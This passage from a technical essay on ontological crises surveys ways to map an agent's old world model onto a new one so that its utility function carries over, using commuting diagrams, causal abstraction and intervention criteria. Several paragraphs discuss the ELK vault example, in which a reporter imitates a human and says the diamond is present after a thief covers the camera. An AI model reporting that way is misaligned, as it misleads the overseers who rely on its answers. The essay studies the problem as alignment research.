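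His example is a robot that has to catch a ball. The robot can't predict much if it tracks only whether it has caught the ball, but if it tracks the ball's position and velocity in three dimensions, it can predict both very well, at least without air resistance. In another example, someone draws red, green and blue balls from an urn without putting them back, knowing how many of each there were at the start. The number of blue balls drawn so far is a good thing to track because it gives the best possible prediction of its own next value. The product of the blue and red counts is a poor choice because different counts can give the same product. A product of 4 can mean four blue balls and one red, in which case drawing another blue ball raises it to 5, or two of each, in which case it rises to 6.

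A model that tracks nothing never makes a wrong prediction, so Jenner also requires the model to contain enough to compute the agent's utility. He suggests looking for the smallest model that does this and makes the square commute, but he doesn't know when there is only one. Wentworth's work on abstraction uses a stricter square, in which the model must predict the world's next state as well as its own. Any model that satisfies the stricter square also satisfies Jenner's.

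The operation along the top can be something other than the passage of time, such as arithmetic. A computer that kept only the 1,000th to 1,010th decimal places of each number could add, with occasional errors, but it could not multiply, because those digits of a product depend on digits throughout both factors. If it instead kept the leading digits and the size of each number, it could do both. Computers store numbers in roughly this way.

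Addition takes two inputs, though, so the map on the left of the square has to translate a pair while the map on the right translates a single number. Jenner's sequel, *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras*, borrows a general rule for this from category theory. A functor F builds a new set F(S) out of any set S, and turns a map between two sets into a map between the sets built from them. If F(S) is the set of pairs of elements of S, then addition is a function from F(S) to S, which mathematicians call an algebra. A model that changes over time is a function in the other direction, from S to F(S), or a coalgebra. The choice of F sets the kind of model:

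| What F(S) contains | Kind of model |
|---|---|
| The elements of S | Deterministic |
| Sets of elements of S | Several possible next states, without probabilities |
| Probability distributions over S | Markov chain |
| A distribution over S for each action | Stochastic model with actions |

A morphism from one coalgebra to another is a map φ for which stepping and then applying F(φ) gives the same result as applying φ and then stepping. In the last row, this condition is φT₁ˣ = T₀ˣφ for a deterministic φ. If F(S) also includes a distribution over observations, a morphism must also satisfy observation matching.

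The framework shows that the commuting square is more general than an ad hoc test for one kind of model, but it does little to help an agent find φ. Its maps are ordinary functions, so de Blanc's stochastic φ doesn't fit without further work. Jenner finds the treatment of probability clunky and worries that this way of thinking about abstraction might be trivial. A commenter on the sequel thought such diagrams were important to keep in mind but doubted that anyone could get anything actionable from them.

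### Viteri's proposal

In his essay *REPL's and ELK*, Scott Viteri proposes using the square to train a map. A human and a machine watch the same world, and each has a function that updates its state when a new observation arrives. The human's utility function is defined only on human states, so Viteri would learn a map F from machine states to human states and give each machine state the utility of the human state it maps to. In the terms used here, F is φ, the machine's model is the new one and the human's is the old one.

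Training starts from a machine state s and follows both sides of the square. One path updates s with the machine's function and then translates, to reach a human state h₁. The other translates s and then updates it with the human's function, to reach h₂. The training process adjusts F to make

Dist(h₁, h₂) + |U(h₁) − U(h₂)|

as small as possible, where Dist is a distance between human states and the two observations come from the same state of the world. The second term makes an error count for more when it affects how good the state seems. Viteri's reason for relying on structure is that the training process can't look up what a state means. It can only pass evidence along, so that if two states correspond, their successors probably do too. He compares this to matching two unlabelled graphs by the pattern of their arrows.

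Commenters asked where the human's update function would come from. A person can't take a complete translated state and report what would follow from it, so someone would first have to train a network to imitate the person. One commenter felt that the proposal assumed away some hard parts, such as finding the state according to the human. Viteri replied by describing a small experiment he was running in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. The "human" sees the majority value in each 5 × 5 square of cells, and the "machine" sees it in each 3 × 3 square. The experiment tests whether the machine can use F to suggest beliefs that improve the human's predictions.

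In the example of the diamond in the vault, this kind of training can favor the direct translator over the human simulator. Suppose we add an action that removes the thief's photograph from the lens, and that in the old model this action has no effect on the diamond. The human simulator then breaks the square, because it translates the stolen diamond as "there" before the photograph is removed and "gone" afterward. The direct translator gives "gone" both times, so it passes. Observation matching had favored the human simulator.

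Jenner objects that F can describe a world that is easy to predict under the human's model but unrelated to the actual one. Suppose that in the old model diamonds never vanish by themselves, and that in the new model a thief is in the vault and about to take the diamond. The direct translator's output changes from "there" to "gone", which the old model didn't predict, so its loss is positive. A map that always describes an undisturbed vault has zero loss. The square treats the old model's transitions as correct, so it penalises the true translation wherever they are wrong.

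Jenner compares two other diagrams, both of which include the world. One requires the translation of the machine's state to equal the state a person would infer directly from the world, which produces the human simulator. The other uses the translation that lets people best predict what actually happens. This second diagram fixes the fault in Viteri's loss, and Jenner thinks it is essentially the same as imitative generalisation, a proposal that Christiano and colleagues discuss in the ELK report. He doubts that any simple extension will produce the direct translator, and thinks some important structure is still missing.

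### Squares that almost commute

Jenner does not define "approximately commutes" but notes that a definition would need a distance between model states and a distribution over the states of the world. Two recent reinforcement learning papers specify such details in different ways.

*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) relaxes the requirement that each step in the simple model match one step in the detailed model. In its example, the detailed model is a grid and the simple one has three states, each of which stands for a region of the grid. Crossing a region takes many steps, and the number depends on where the agent enters, so no exact homomorphism exists. The paper instead lets one step in the simple model correspond to a policy in the detailed one, which the agent follows until it leaves the region. A step is realizable if a single policy, from every point where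 the agent might enter, comes close to the chance of reaching the next region and the reward that the simple model predicts. The calculation discounts late arrivals. With γ = 0.95, an exit after 11 steps counts for 0.57 and one after 21 steps for 0.34. If the agent might enter at either distance and the simple model predicted 0.6, the prediction would be too high by 0.26 in the worse case.

Every MDP homomorphism is a special case of their definition, and some realizable abstractions are not homomorphisms. This gives a partial answer to a question de Blanc left open, about models whose time steps differ in length. The guarantee is loose, however. If the rewards are realized exactly and the transition probabilities are within β, the value lost is at most

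β|S̄| / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄))

where |S̄| is the number of simple states and γ̄ is the simple model's discount factor. With three states, both discount factors at 0.95 and a β of 0.01, the bound is 240, but rewards between 0 and 1 can never add up to more than 20. To guarantee a loss below 1, β would have to be about 0.00004.

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) allows stochastic maps. An encoder sends detailed states and actions to simple ones, and a decoder sends them back, much as φ and φ⁻¹ do. Rosas measures what this round trip loses by comparing the decoded states and actions with the originals, using a distance related to the one Panangaden and colleagues describe. His main theorem divides the error in the agent's values into a part that comes from not having fully solved the simple problem and a part that comes from the simplification. The agent should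 therefore start with a coarse model and refine it once the first part has shrunk to the size of the second. Rosas finds suitable models by trading off the round-trip distance against the number of bits the encoder retains. If the encoder is deterministic and the distance is zero, the result is again bisimulation and MDP homomorphisms.

Rosas's distance is more useful for choosing φ than de Blanc's error measure because it grows only as far as a difference affects rewards. De Blanc's measure can be infinite over a difference that hardly matters. The version of the distance that Rosas uses to fit the encoder averages over a chosen distribution of states, so it can leave out states that never occur. But Rosas and Cipollone and colleagues both start from a detailed model with known rewards, and Cipollone and colleagues also take the map as given. An agent in an ontological crisis has to choose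 φ before its new model has any rewards. Once it defines those rewards as U∘φ, it can't tell whether φ was a good choice by comparing rewards.

### Dynamics in an agent's behaviour

Independent evidence suggests that transition probabilities are hard for a general agent to do without. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can query a sufficiently general agent can work out its environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment in which every state is reachable from every other.

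The method offers the agent a bet. Suppose the question is how often action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent must try a in s a hundred times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals, that s′ follows at most k times or that it follows more than k times. If the true probability is 0.3, a good agent bets on "more" when k is small and switches to "at most" when k reaches about 30. The switching point reveals the probability. If the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, on goals with up to n successive parts, the error in recovering a probability p is at most

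√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error bound is about 0.07, small enough to tell an exit probability of 0.3 from one of 0.5. By contrast, an agent whose goals concern only the next step can be optimal and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error shrank as the theorem predicts, even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals.

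*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they only partly observe. An agent that chooses at random must still learn its environment, but the recovered model is less accurate, and Cifuentes has to assume that δ is below one half.

These theorems support the view that goals depend on dynamics. An agent that can pursue a wide range of goals over the old model's states must encode the transitions between those states in its behaviour, so a translation that scrambled the transitions would spoil most of those goals. The theorems don't supply the translation, because the person asking the questions has to state each goal in terms of states that both parties already share. Richens and colleagues also point out that if two variables change in the same step, almost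 any transition probabilities are compatible with either one causing the other.

### Results for the test cases

Dynamics give no guidance in the duplicate-state case, since the square commutes whatever weight φ puts on g.

The answer in the common-cause case depends on how long a step lasts. If a step is a whole round, forgetting the coin maps model A onto model B. No deterministic map goes from model B to model A, because any of model A's eight states can come next and a deterministic map can send model B's four states to at most four of them. A stochastic map φ can go in that direction. Each round is drawn independently of the last, so the square commutes if φ turns model B's probabilities for a round into model A's. Only one map meets this condition and also matches observations, and it is the map that distribution matching gave.

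If the round is divided into smaller steps, in which the coin lands, then X1 appears, then X2, no deterministic map exists in either direction. In model A, once the coin has landed on 1, X1 will be 1 with probability 0.9, but every state of model B before X1 appears gives a probability of one half. A map from model B to model A would have to assign the coin a side before X1 appeared, and model A would then predict 0.9 or 0.1 where model B predicts one half. A stochastic map can still translate model B into model A. The probability that the translated coin is on 1 starts at one half, rises to 0.9 if X1 is 1, and reaches 0.988 if X2 is 1 as well. Even a stochastic map can't translate model A into model B if it must also match observations, because model A's coin affects the future in a way that model B's states can't represent.

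In the lamp case, the identity passes if only the two states that occur count, and the two mismatched states may then map to anything. If all four states count, the identity fails because the models disagree about what follows the mismatched states. The second candidate map sends each mismatched state to the matched state with the same latch value. It makes the square commute whichever model is the old one, but it fails observation matching because it translates a dark lamp as a lit one. No map satisfies both conditions in all four states. If the keeper model is the new one, an agent that adopted the second map and wanted the lamp on would see no loss when something switched the lamp off permanently.

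## Preserving causal role

Both lamp models specify what happens after the lamp and latch stop matching, but nothing in either model could make them stop matching. Only an outside influence could do that, and describing one requires a model that records what each variable depends on.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model, called a structural causal model. It has background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and a probability distribution over them. Each variable of interest has a function that computes its value from the background variables and some of the other variables of interest, and these dependencies form no loops. The intervention do(X=x) replaces X's function with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the background probabilities unchanged.

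In one of their examples, someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum and difference. If the reported sum is 2, the difference must be 0, because both dice show 1. But if the person reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, which is the intervention do(sum = 2), the chance of a zero difference stays at one in six. An intervention can even have the opposite effect from the one the observed data suggest. In another example, 74 per cent of patients who take a drug survive and only 32 per cent of those who don't, yet 25 per cent would survive if everyone took it and 40 per cent if nobody did. Those who take the drug survive more often because doctors usually prescribe it for a symptom that only patients with natural resistance to the disease ever have.

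The common-cause models differ in the same way. In model A, X1 and X2 each depend on the coin and their own noise, and in model B, X2 depends on X1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that X2 = 1 after seeing X1 = 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Chance that X2 = 1 after do(X1=1) | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Chance that X1 = 1 after seeing X2 = 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Chance that X1 = 1 after do(X2=1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

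In model A, forcing X1 to 1 cuts X1 off from the coin, so its value is no longer related to X2's. In model B, X2 still copies X1. Forcing X2 instead would not distinguish the models, because X2 doesn't affect X1 in either.

In the lamp case, forcing the lamp off for one step while the latch is at 1 distinguishes the models, because the lamp comes back on only in the follower model. Holding the lamp off at every step would hide this difference, because it would stay off in both models.

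### What observation leaves open

These pairs are artificial, but rivals of this kind are common. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory, sorts causal questions into three layers. The lowest includes how many patients who took the drug survived, the next how many would survive if everyone took it, and the highest whether a particular patient who died without it would have lived with it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that for almost any structural causal model, the answers in a lower layer don't determine all the answers in a higher one. A model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

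For every model, another model predicts the same observations but a different result for some intervention, so the first layer never determines the second. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes this as essentially a way of stating that correlation never implies causation without further assumptions.

If some of the variables are correlated, the rival can be a model in which a single background variable sets all their values, so that none of them affects another. Doing this to model B gives a close relative of model A. If the variables are all independent, the rival needs an effect that observation can't detect. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which treatment and recovery are independent in the data, and each occurs half the time. In the rival model, each patient has two hidden fair coins and takes the treatment only if they match. She recovers if the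 first coin is 1, or if the first is 0, the second is 1 and she takes the treatment. Patients in the second group never take the treatment by choice, because their coins don't match. The data therefore look the same as before, although treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4. The lamp models likewise differ only in states that the world never enters by itself.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) treats deterministic models that have identical histories but respond differently to intervention as a finite case of the same theorem. Observation can leave out a lot of information. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which a fixed-length description can answer every observational question, while the description needed for interventional questions grows with the square of the model's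 size.

An agent in an ontological crisis is better placed than a scientist with only data because it has both models in full. It can compute what each model predicts for any intervention and compare the results, but it needs a rule for comparing interventions on different variables.

### Exact transformations

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, supply such a rule. Each of their models comes with a list of allowed interventions, which includes the empty intervention, ∅, that leaves everything alone. The rule uses two maps. One, τ, sends states of a detailed model to states of a simpler one. The other, ω, sends the detailed model's allowed interventions to those of the simpler model. The simpler model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if

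τ(P^do(i)) = Q^do(ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i

Here P^do(i) is the detailed model's distribution over states under i, and Q is the corresponding distribution in the simpler model. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same distribution as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the simpler model. When the new model is the detailed one and the old model is the simpler one, τ is the state map φ. The detailed model's empty intervention normally maps to the simpler model's empty intervention, and the condition then includes distribution matching.

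Past experiments on how total cholesterol affects heart disease gave conflicting results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which on the current consensus does harm, and HDL, which does good. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) give a stylised numerical version of this example in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*. Suppose the disease score is on average twice the LDL level minus the HDL level, and the two levels vary independently with equal variance. A model based on total cholesterol then fits the observations with a slope of one half. But adding one unit of LDL raises the score by 2, while adding one unit of HDL lowers it by 1. No single prediction for do(total = t) can be right in both cases, so the model based on the total is not an exact transformation of the model that separates LDL and HDL.

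Averages do better under the right conditions. Suppose a building has n heaters and m rooms, and each heater spreads its warmth differently but adds the same total, a, per unit of power. The heaters then contribute (an/m)h to the average room temperature, where h is the average heater setting. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a model of the two averages is an exact transformation of such a linear model, provided every intervention sets all the heaters, all the rooms or both. (They print the coefficient as a/m, but the averages require the extra n.) This condition excludes turning up one heater, which doesn't fix the average setting and so has no obvious counterpart in the simpler model.

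ω must meet two further conditions. It has to reach every intervention on the simpler model's list, so that each one has at least one counterpart in the detailed model. It also has to preserve order: if one intervention consists of another plus some extra changes, the same must be true of their translations. Rubenstein and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose X1 is always 1, X2 varies, and the simpler model keeps only their sum. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1. Setting X1 to 0 as well makes it 0. In the detailed model, the second change can follow the first without undoing it, but "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0" contradict each other. The distributions match for every intervention on the list, and only the condition on order rules the translation out.

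If one model is an exact transformation of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is an exact transformation of the third. An agent that changed models several times could therefore chain its maps together.

### Two ways to hide a difference

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. Any two models, however unrelated, are exact transformations of each other if each gives probability 1 to one setting of its background variables and allows only the empty intervention. In that case, τ can send every state of the first model to the single state that occurs in the second, and a similar map works in reverse. These probabilities leave out how the models behave under every other background setting. Beckers and Halpern therefore require τ and ω to work for every probability distribution over the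 detailed model's background variables, and call the result a uniform transformation.

Restricting the allowed interventions can also hide a causal difference between models. In another of their counterexamples, both models have two variables, X1 and X2, with values 0 and 1. In the copying model, X2 always equals X1. In the independent model, each variable has its own background cause. The copying model allows only interventions that set X1, and the independent model allows only those that set both variables to the same value. If τ is the identity and ω pairs do(X1=0) with do(X1=0, X2=0), and do(X1=1) with do(X1=1, X2=1), then both variables equal the value that was set after every allowed intervention, whatever the background probabilities. Each model is therefore a uniform transformation of the other, even though X1 affects X2 only in the copying model.

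The problem comes from choosing ω separately from τ. If τ leaves every state unchanged, there is no good reason for ω to turn an intervention on one variable into an intervention on two. Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ instead. To translate an intervention, they apply τ to every detailed state in which the variables have the values the intervention sets. If the results are exactly the simpler states in which certain variables have certain values, the translation sets those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention has no translation. In the counterexample, do(X1=0) now translates to itself, and its effect on X2 differs between the models.

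A τ-abstraction is a pair of models that meets three conditions:

- τ reaches every state of the simpler model.
- A second map, from the detailed model's background conditions onto those of the simpler model, makes the two models agree under every background condition and every allowed intervention.
- The interventions allowed in the simpler model are exactly the translations of those allowed in the detailed one.

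The definition doesn't mention probabilities. It still allows a modeller to leave interventions off the list. Beckers and Halpern therefore also define a strong τ-abstraction, in which the detailed model allows every intervention that has a translation, and the translations cover every possible intervention in the simpler model.

Strong abstraction rules out some sensible simplifications. Suppose a detailed model gives an object's mass, velocity and height, and a simpler one gives its kinetic and potential energy. Once the mass is fixed, velocity and height can still produce any combination of the two energies. The rule therefore translates "set the mass" as "do nothing", although doubling the mass of a moving object above the ground doubles both energies. The simpler model is still an ordinary τ-abstraction if the modeller allows only interventions that set mass, velocity and height together,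 which is a reasonable restriction for some purposes.

These objections do not apply in the same form to causal spaces, which Park and colleagues introduced in *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (2023). A causal space specifies the effects of intervening on every subset of the variables, so there is no list of interventions to shorten. It also takes probabilities as basic, so there are no underlying deterministic equations for them to hide. This answers Beckers and Halpern within the framework, but a critic who thinks deterministic mechanisms matter will see their absence as the problem.

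### The test cases under intervention

The common-cause case shows how ignoring interventions can mislead an agent. Model A is the old model, with a utility of 1 when the coin is on 1, and model B is the new one. Under the map found by distribution matching, the state in which X1 and X2 are both 1 has a utility of 0.988. If the agent later gains the ability to set X1 and X2, it will set both to 1 and expect a utility of 0.988. In the old model, X1 and X2 are only evidence about the coin, so setting them would not affect it and the expected utility would remain 0.5.

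No other map avoids the problem as long as each intervention on X1 translates to itself. In model B, nothing else affects X1, so not intervening gives the same distribution as choosing between do(X1=0) and do(X1=1) with a fair coin. Translating a mixture gives the mixture of the translations, even if φ is stochastic. A map that gets both interventions right would therefore make X1 and X2 match half the time when nobody intervenes, but in model A they match 82 per cent of the time.

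The agent could avoid this problem by choosing a different ω. Suppose the only interventions are on X1 in model B and on the coin in model A, and ω pairs forcing X1 with forcing the coin. Then φ can ignore X2 and send each value of X1 to the distribution that model A has when the coin is forced to that value. The commuting condition holds exactly, and the translated utility is the value of X1. But the map fails observation matching, because when the agent sees that X1 is 1, the translation gives X1 only a 90 per cent chance of being 1.

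The lamp case has no such escape if forcing the lamp on and forcing it off both count and each translates to itself. Let the keeper model be the old one and the follower model the new one. In the follower model, two states that differ only in the lamp lead to the same next state. Because nothing in the keeper model changes by itself, φ can preserve dynamics only if it gives those two states the same translation. Forcing the lamp on and forcing it off would then have the same translated result, but in the keeper model their results differ. No map works in the other direction either. This rules out the map that treated a dark lamp as a lit one, without relying on what the agent sees.

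In the duplicate-state case, the old model has a variable that could be set to g or to h, and the new model has no corresponding variable. If those interventions count, ω can't reach both, because every intervention available in the new model leaves the world in k. This failure means that no action in the new model, by anyone, would bring about g rather than h. If the interventions don't count, the weight on g stays where the earlier criteria left it.

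### Measuring a near miss

Exact maps will be rare when the models disagree, and Rubenstein and colleagues suggest softening the condition so that the distributions need only be close. One way to do it is to take the worst case over the allowed interventions:

error(φ) = maxᵢ d(φP₁^do(i), P₀^do(ω(i)))

P₁ belongs to the new model and P₀ to the old, and d is the total variation distance, which is at most 1. With only the empty intervention on the list, the distribution-matching map for the common-cause case has an error of 0. Adding interventions on X1 raises the error to 0.40, because the translated coin is 1 with probability 0.9 after do(X1=1), while the old model's coin is 1 with probability 0.5. The mixture argument also shows that no map can bring the error below 0.20 if ω leaves interventions on X1 unchanged.

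Total variation suits an agent that may change models more than once. A stochastic map never increases this distance between two distributions, so the error of a chain of maps is at most the sum of the errors of the individual maps. KL divergence does not guarantee this. Three successive maps with errors of 0.05 each would leave the agent within 0.15 of its first model. For utilities between 0 and 1, expected utility would then be off by at most 0.15 under any intervention that appears on all the lists.

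Because the error is the maximum over the listed interventions, adding interventions to the list can never reduce it. An agent could instead weight interventions by how likely they are, so that one far-fetched intervention would not determine the error. The agent would then also have to choose the weights, because neither model specifies them.

### Which interventions count

Every result so far depends on a list of interventions, and Jørgensen and colleagues argue that such lists are harder to interpret than they look. In their opening dialogue, Sofia is sure that A causes B and tells Omar to check by setting B to 5, which should leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, and A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and should try again. When he gets the result she predicted, she takes it as confirmation. Her test could not have failed, because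 she counts an action as an intervention on B alone only if it gives the result she predicted.

A supporter of model B could use the same defence in the common-cause case. Suppose an agent forces X1 to 1 and finds that X2 is 1 only half the time, as model A predicts. The supporter can say that the agent also replaced X2's usual response to X1 with a fair coin flip. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this circular reading, every causal model that fits the observations also fits every experiment.

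The circular reading is hard to avoid by appealing to good sense. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that each sound reasonable:

1. If an action has the same effect as an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. One action never counts as two interventions with different effects.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model includes.
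4. An action that creates new dependencies between variables, of a kind the model's arrows don't allow, counts as no intervention at all.

Together these leave only the circular reading for every action that changes anything, so we must drop at least one of them to get a test that a model could fail.

Two of their alternatives classify the action differently in the common-cause case. One counts only interventions that set variables without regard to their usual causes. Forcing X1 leaves X2 unrelated to X1, so this rule classifies the action as an intervention on both variables, and model B is not refuted. The other favours interventions on single variables and classifies the action as do(X1=1), which makes model B's prediction of 0.82 false.

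A third alternative counts only the simplest action that would carry out an intervention, which requires a measure of simplicity. In their example, a person can stand in one of six places, three on the left and three on the right. Two on the left give a reward and the third gives a penalty. If the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three at random, going left brings a reward two times in three. If the simplest way is to walk to the nearest place on the left, which is the one with the penalty, going left always brings the penalty. Whether "going left tends to bring a reward" is a correct causal claim depends on which of these actions counts as going left.

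Rubenstein and colleagues have a partial answer for the old model. ω maps at least one of the new model's interventions to each intervention on the old model's list, so if the new model's interventions correspond to real actions, the old model's do too. But someone must still connect the new model to real actions. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction rests on an infinite regress unless we explicitly interpret actions as interventions.

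### The criteria in order of their interventions

The simplest way to end the regress is to use the agent's own actions as the interventions. De Blanc's action symbols stay the same when the model changes, so "take action x" means the same thing in both models, and nobody has to decide what counts as taking it. In causal terms, choosing an action sets a variable from outside. Forecasts that depend on the agent's actions are therefore interventional predictions, and a map that satisfies forecast matching already respects the interventions an agent makes through its own actions.

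This allows one to order the criteria by the interventions they require a map to respect.

| Criterion | Interventions | What must agree afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | None | The distribution of translated states |
| Forecast matching | The agent's actions | What the agent observes |
| Dynamics-preserving | The agent's actions | The whole translated state |
| Causal-role-preserving | The agent's actions and settings of inner variables | The whole translated state |

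The order of the criteria concerns interventions, not overall strictness. A map that preserves dynamics can still fail to match observations, as the lamp case showed. When forecast matching and dynamics preservation apply to every state, including those that never occur, they also cover an intervention that sets the entire state. Only the last criterion, preserving causal role, requires the agent to say what it would mean to change one inner variable without changing the others.

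The boundary between the last two rows depends on the agent's body. For example, giving the agent a switch for the lamp would turn an intervention on an inner variable into one of its actions. Preserving causal role therefore resembles preserving forecasts for an agent with more actuators. An empiricist may ask why an agent should care about actuators it doesn't have. The agent may acquire them later, after it has already translated its utility function. Other people and natural accidents can also change variables that the agent can't.

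### Evidence from robust agents

Richens and Everitt, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), give a reason to think that capable agents need this kind of causal knowledge. They consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment described by a causal model, and represent changes in circumstances as interventions on the environment's variables. If the agent chooses well under a wide enough range of these interventions, an observer can recover the causal model of the variables that matter to its utility from its choices. The recovery is exact if the agent always chooses optimally and approximate if it falls slightly short.

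The method resembles the bets that Richens and colleagues later used to recover transition probabilities. It mixes two changes of circumstance in varying proportions to find the point at which the agent's decision switches. In the common-cause case, for example, one could force X1 to 1 and vary the odds on X2. An agent that acted on model A would start to prefer a bet on X2 = 1 once the odds made a 0.5 chance worth taking, and an agent that acted on model B would do so once they made a 0.82 chance worth taking. Bets in undisturbed rounds would not show which model an agent was using.

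The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables in question, which excludes most of the planning problems in which an ontological crisis would matter. It also implies little about the agent's internal variables. The experimenter supplies the environment's variables and decides what counts as a change to one of them. The theorem shows that the agent's choices carry information about how those variables affect each other, but the agent might store that information in any form. If its old and new models describe the same environment in different variables, the theorem gives no correspondence between them.

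### Interventions through a reporter, and through programs

The vault example shows how the ordering condition on ω can pick out a good translation. Suppose the old model has two variables, the diamond and the camera image, and the image always shows whether the diamond is there. The new model adds the lens, which stays clear unless someone covers it with a photograph. The direct translator keeps the diamond and the image and drops the lens. Covering the lens in the new model then corresponds to setting the image in the old one, and every combination of theft and covering translates consistently. A map that infers the diamond's presence from the image, as the human simulator does, has to translate theft as "remove the diamond" and theft with a covered lens as "put the diamond there". The second intervention extends the first, but their translations contradict each other, so no order-preserving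 ω exists for this map. This result depends on treating the photograph as an intervention. If the new model instead assigns a probability to the thief's actions, the direct translator fails even when nobody intervenes, because in the old model the image is never wrong.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) discusses a proposal to use the reporter to define interventions on the predictor. The natural way to do this is to alter the predictor's internal state until the reporter's answer changes from "there" to "gone", run the predictor forward, and compare the result with what a person would expect. If the reporter is the direct translator, the alteration has to remove the diamond, so someone who later opens the vault will find it empty. If the reporter only reads the image, altering the image may be enough, and the diamond will still be there when the vault is opened.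 The method needs a standard for which alteration is smallest, and a person's expectations are a poor guide wherever the old model is wrong.

Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) avoids translating between physical models by making the agent's utility depend on which programs the universe runs and what they output. A hypothesis relates the outputs of programs to physical states, and an operation called the bridge transform uses it to work out which programs are running. Roughly, a program counts as running if the physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. This is an intervention on a mathematical fact, and it has the same meaning under any theory of physics. An agent that valued the running of a particular mind, for example, could therefore carry its goal from one physics to another. But the goal has to be expressible in terms of programs, which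 is awkward for goals about diamonds or lamps. Under what Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle, an agent also can't prefer that a program not run, so it couldn't count the end of a program that simulated suffering as an improvement.

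## Trivial and ambiguous maps

A map can commute with every step of both models and still translate a utility function badly. The simplest example is a map that gives every new state the same translation.

### Constant maps

The square commutes if φ sends every new state to the same distribution over old states and the old model's transitions leave that distribution unchanged, because both routes around the square then end at that distribution. In *Conversationism*, a later essay on training maps between agents, Viteri found that sending every state to the uniform distribution gave zero loss. The uniform distribution works whenever the old dynamics permute the states, since shuffling equally likely states leaves them equally likely. Constant maps also exist for other dynamics, because every finite Markov chain has at least one distribution that its transitions leave unchanged. If m moves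 to c with probability 0.3 and c moves to m with probability 0.4, that distribution is 4/7 on m and 3/7 on c.

Under a constant map, all new states have the same utility, so the agent has no reason to prefer one plan to another. The model in *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* that tracks nothing has the same fault. Adding a term for errors in utility, as in Viteri's earlier loss, doesn't help because the two translated states are always identical.

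Actions rule out some constant maps, because every action must leave unchanged the distribution that the map assigns to all new states. In the four-cell corridor, stepping right leaves a distribution unchanged only if the agent is certain to be in cell 4, and stepping left only if it is certain to be in cell 1, so no constant map commutes with both. But if the old model has a state that no action can leave, such as the agent's death, φ can map every new state to it and preserve the dynamics exactly.

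One remedy is to require the map to be surjective, so that every old state is the translation of some new state. Stochastic maps need a stronger condition, because the uniform map already gives every old state some weight. But surjectivity also excludes some good maps. For example, someone who stops believing in ghosts needs a map that doesn't translate any new state into an old state with ghosts.

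De Blanc's map back, φ⁻¹, is another remedy for trivial maps. If φ is constant, no map back can recover the new state from its translation, and the method penalises this loss. Between two identical six-state cycles, a constant map has a penalty of at least 6 log 6, or about 10.8, in each direction, while the correct renaming has none. Viteri considered penalising maps that send random pairs of states close together, but he thought this was ad hoc.

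Jenner, in a comment on the essay, preferred to specify some information that matters and require that the map preserve it, much as he had earlier required that a model contain enough information to compute the agent's utility. This works if the utility function is already defined on the detailed model. In an ontological crisis it isn't, and any φ, even a constant one, makes U∘φ computable. The agent could require U∘φ to take more than one value, but an agent that valued only absolute rest, and now believes there is no such thing, would then have to invent a difference to care about.

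### One cycle, five translations

Viteri's essay uses a pair of models to show a different problem. The new model is a cycle of six states, numbered 0 to 5. The old model has five states in two separate cycles. In the first, a leads to b, b to c and c back to a. In the second, x and y alternate.

Once φ(0) is chosen, the commuting square determines the rest of the map. State 1 must map to the state that follows φ(0) in the old model, state 2 to the state after that, and so on. After six steps the translation returns to φ(0), because 6 is a multiple of both 3 and 2. Each of the five possible choices of φ(0) therefore gives exactly one deterministic map. The table shows the translated utilities if a and x have utility 1 and the other old states have utility 0.

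| Translations of states 0 to 5 | Translated utilities |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, a, b, c | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| b, c, a, b, c, a | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| c, a, b, c, a, b | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| x, y, x, y, x, y | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| y, x, y, x, y, x | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |

An agent choosing between state 0 and state 2 would take state 0 under the map that starts with a, take state 2 under the map that starts with b, and be indifferent under the other three. Every mixture of the five maps also preserves the dynamics. An even mixture of all five is the uniform map, which gives every state a utility of 0.4.

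The maps that start with a, b and c differ by a symmetry, which is a renaming of a model's states that leaves its transitions as they were. If σ is a symmetry of the old model and φ preserves dynamics, then so does σφ, because

T₀σφ = σT₀φ = σφT₁

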